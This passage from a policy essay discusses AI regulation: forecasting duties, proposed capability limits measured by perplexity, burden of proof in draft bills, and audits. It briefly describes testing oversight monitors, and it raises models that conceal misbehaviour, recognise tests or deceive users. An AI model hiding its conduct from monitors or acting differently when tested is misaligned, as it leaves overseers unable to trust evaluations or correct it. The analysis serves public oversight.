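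The forecasting duties are harder to meet because no one has had much success in forecasting dispositions. Samwald and colleagues allow for this by accepting time ranges and probability distributions, provided that developers state their assumptions and uncertainties. A company could comply with a range so wide that it gives regulators no warning. But such estimates at least create a record, and the code requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been.

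The right size for that margin does depend on unsettled science. The code calls for lighter tests at set points, which developers may define by time, stage of development or computing power. A few such points may be enough if a dangerous ability improves steadily. But if the ability can appear suddenly between two tests, a model may have it for some time before the next one. This delay matters most when the developer is already using the model internally.

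The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and it directs developers to extrapolate from current research trends when they identify risks.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested metric is perplexity.

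Measuring perplexity requires only a test, and a company that wants to stop before a limit can usually forecast its loss if its methods haven't changed much. Choosing the limit is harder because it requires forecasting what models can do at a given loss. Perplexity also has no obvious level that corresponds to human ability. People's intelligence doesn't depend on how well they guess the next token of a program, so a low loss doesn't by itself show how far a model exceeds them.

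Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers can test this by instructing a model to misbehave in a harmless setting and counting how often the monitors notice. Such a test can prove that monitoring has failed, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring works, since a model might conceal its behaviour better on its own initiative than on request. Knowledge of the model's internals would be valuable here. Amodei (2026) similarly says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control depends partly on how well developers can look inside a model, and also on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. A legislature can impose that requirement before interpretability improves.

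Several of the gaps in OpenAI's proposal have little to do with science. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies obey the limits or what would happen to companies that don't. They also leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, a question no experiment could answer.

### Who has to prove what

In a law on dangerous models, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the state of the science. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A law could, for example, let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model was dangerous.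 Forecasters would find it hard to provide that proof, and without it the developer could release the model. If the law instead required developers to demonstrate safety, the same uncertainty would keep the model off the market.

A single bill could also combine measures that need very different amounts of science. It might place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for damage their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would need good tests. A court deciding liability would have to establish what the model did and what damage followed, but not why the network did it. Officials limiting the growth of capabilities would need a reliable measure of capability and some forecast of how much the next training run will add.

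Audits may be premature where no agreed measure exists. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, so an auditor would be certifying somebody's judgement. Cotra's title suggests making the evidence public first. Legislators seem to be moving that way, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

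### Which questions depend on the science

People already know enough to decide some of the main public questions, including who should pay when a model causes damage, whether companies must publish test results and report accidents, and whether a company should withdraw a model that has deceived its users. How much risk to accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software is a question of values, although better estimates of the risk would help people answer it.

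Other decisions need forecasts. A government that wants to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it has to know roughly what a model trained with a given amount of computing power, or to a given loss, will be able to do. It can set a provisional limit without this knowledge, but it should expect to change the limit and should write the law to allow this.

Explanations of a model's internals matter most when a developer claims that good test results prove a very capable model safe. If the model may recognise the tests, more tests of the same kind don't settle whether it is safe, and the public has reason to ask for other evidence or for restrictions on what the model can do. The public also has reason to ask for these when a developer claims that a repair will work on the next model but nobody knows why it worked on this one.

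None of these decisions requires agreement on what "emergent" means. Journalists and legislators can avoid most of the confusion by naming the behaviour, the model that showed it and the conditions under which it did.
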